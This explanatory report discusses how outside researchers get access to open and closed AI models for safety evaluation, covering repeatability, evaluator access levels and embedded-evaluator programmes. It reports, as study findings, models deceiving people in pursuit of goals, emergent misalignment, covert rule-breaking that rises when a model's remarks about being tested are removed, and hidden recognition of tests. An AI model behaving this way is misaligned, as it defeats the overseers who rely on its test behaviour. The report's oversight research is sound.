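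In the audit, Peng and Nair also tested models they had trained themselves. One model used a standard mathematical routine that has different versions for different processors. When they switched versions but kept the weights and the 200 test cases the same, the model's average error rose from 0.0125 to 0.0885. Anyone who wants others to be able to repeat a result therefore has to publish the exact software along with the weights and test cases.

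### Whether findings on open models hold for closed ones

A result that anyone can repeat on an open model is less useful if it doesn't apply to the stronger closed models that most people use. Most of the evidence on whether results carry over comes from running similar tests on both kinds of model. It suggests that open models are a better guide to whether a closed model shows a behaviour than to how often it does.

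Open-weight and closed models can misbehave in similar ways. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B could deceive people in pursuit of a goal, as could closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that they then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. This happened with OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and less often with an open-weight Qwen model. The mechanism may be similar too. Later that year, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that controlled the effect, and Anna Soligo and colleagues found one in a smaller Qwen model.

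Rates measured on an open model, however, can be badly wrong for closed ones. When a hint changed its answer, the open model DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hint more often than the closed model Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. In the US government's tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with far more malicious requests than the American models did. The difference probably has more to do with how the companies trained their safeguards than with general ability.

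Other questions depend on how capable the model is. GPT-6 Astra's successor solved nearly all the problems with small networks that Astra had found hard, while the open-weight models solved few. A study of the open models alone would have concluded that AI was poor at these problems. Stronger models may also be better at recognising a test. When Apollo Research and OpenAI removed remarks about being tested from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, its rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. If a weaker open model seldom recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests may be better evidence of how it normally behaves than a stronger model's would be.

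The best open-weight model is only a few months behind the best public closed one, but most outside researchers work on much smaller models, which are further behind. They can reduce the uncertainty about whether a result applies to closed models by repeating the experiment on open models of several sizes and from several developers. If an effect grows with size or appears in every family, it is more likely to occur in a closed model. If it appears in only one family, it may come from that developer's training data. When open models fail at a task, that is only weak evidence that stronger models would fail too.

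The most convincing way to check whether a result from an open model holds for a closed one is to run the same experiment on the closed model. The closed model's weights don't need to be public for this. A researcher can develop and publish the method on an open model, then ask the closed model's developer for enough supervised access to repeat the experiment.

### What outside evaluators have received

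Charnock and colleagues describe access by what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine these into three levels, which they relate to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The table's last column shows what companies had provided by January 2026, judging by public information.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Provided by January 2026? |
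|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training, with the raw chain of thought | General, such as the system's instructions and the topics left out of training | At least 20 working days | Queries, yes, but sometimes for a week or less |
| 2 | Also fine-tuning, control over sampling, and token probabilities | Also how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 working days | Some of it, by some companies |
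| 3 | Also activations and gradients | Also the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 working days | No |

At that time, according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. They think companies could already provide the second level without much risk. One dimension can't simply replace another. Full knowledge of the training data won't reveal a backdoor that can be found only by examining activations, and an evaluator with only a week doesn't have time to use either the data or the activations.

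Access has widened since then. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluator test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. In November, the research company Goodfire agreed to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, which goes beyond the access Charnock and colleagues had found.

### Forms of supervised access

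A developer can let visiting researchers work on its own computers, which keeps the weights on site, or it can run their experiments for them. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American project, already runs researchers' experiments on open-weight models. Researchers send code that reads or changes activations, and the project runs it on a large model and returns the results, so they don't need their own processors. The developer of a closed model could offer a similar service, although it would see every experiment and could block those it disliked.

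A simpler interface would return activations and leave the analysis to the researcher. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have this by default whenever a model might be hiding an ability or recognising tests. It cites Anthropic's analysis of its closed model Mythos Preview. The model wrote that it might be in a test in 0.8% of cases. Its activations suggested the same in a further 6.5%, which outsiders with only the text would have missed because the model never mentioned it. Apollo Research also asks for a way to steer the model, and proposes that outside evaluators receive whatever access the company's own evaluators used.

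Interfaces that return numbers can leak information about the model. A model computes its token scores by multiplying its last activation, a list of d numbers, by a matrix. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same d columns, however large the vocabulary. Someone who collects enough complete lists can calculate how many are linearly independent, which gives d, the width of the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients could reveal much more, possibly the weights. A service that runs experiments and returns only the conclusions is safer but allows fewer methods.

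The newest form of supervised access places evaluators inside the company for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before release could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The argument also applies to published weights, which are normally those of the finished model, unless the developer releases checkpoints from earlier in training, as Ai2 does for Olmo.

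In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and METR will publish its assessments, though Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive findings. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, and can test checkpoints from it.

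Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows how much control a developer can keep when it hosts outside researchers. For six weeks, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, read raw chains of thought and review some of OpenAI's internal tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can, however, report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so readers can judge how far to trust the rest of the report.

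OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but finds Goodfire's part closer to contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

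The table compares these arrangements with publication.

| | Independence | Repeatability | Cost | Methods | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | High: nobody's permission is needed | Anyone with the same files and software can repeat the work | Researchers need hardware, a lot of it for the largest models | Any that the weights allow | None for the weights, but researchers can keep their tests secret |
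| On-site work | The developer chooses the visitors | Only other visitors can repeat it | Travel, and the developer's staff time | Potentially any | Strong |
| Remote experiments | The developer can see and refuse experiments | Good if the developer keeps old versions | Low for researchers | Whatever the service supports | The weights stay private, the experiments don't |
| Interface that returns activations | The developer decides who gets an account | Good if the developer keeps old versions | Low to moderate | Reading activations, and changing them if the interface allows it | The numbers may reveal parts of the model |
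| Evaluators inside the company | The developer approves staff and may remove findings | Poor | Months of experts' time on both sides | Widest range of evidence, including checkpoints, records and staff | Strong, at some cost to the published report |

### The case against publishing

A developer can easily withdraw a closed model, but not one whose weights it has published. OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the model card for its open-weight models, acknowledges that determined attackers could train away the models' refusals or train them to do harm. OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. If researchers find a dangerous flaw, a developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Because a developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, it has good reason to wait when the possible harm is severe and hard to estimate.

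The usual argument for openness is that it lets more people find and fix flaws. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, set out the cases for and against openness in early 2024 and concluded that people tend to settle the uncertainty according to their own priorities. A stronger argument for openness is that if the best models are all closed, the companies that profit from them also decide who may investigate them. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that developers' access programmes let them favour research that suits their own priorities or threatens their business less. A company may be least willing to admit a scientist who suspects that its main product is unsafe.

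This is a serious objection to leaving access to the companies, but it doesn't show that they should publish every model. An independent body could choose the researchers, for instance, while the company keeps the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, calls for a system of access governed by several parties. Such a body would still admit only a limited number of people, and a researcher with an unusual idea could probably try it sooner by downloading a published model.

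The risk of a release also depends on what people can already download. A model much weaker than the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro gives most attackers little they don't already have, so the case against publishing is strongest for models more capable than any open one. Developers could therefore publish some closed models when they retire them, which would let others repeat earlier research. They would first have to check that attacks developed on the old model don't also work on its successors, because attacks found on open models have worked on closed ones.

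### A rule for choosing

If a model with public weights shows the behaviour, researchers should study it there so that others can repeat the work. If the question concerns a particular closed model, its training, or an ability that no open model has, they need supervised access. They should ask the developer to preserve the exact version for a second team, and insist on the right to publish unfavourable results and to say which requests the developer refused. Asking a developer to release a model's weights makes sense when many teams need to work independently and the model would add little to what attackers can already download.
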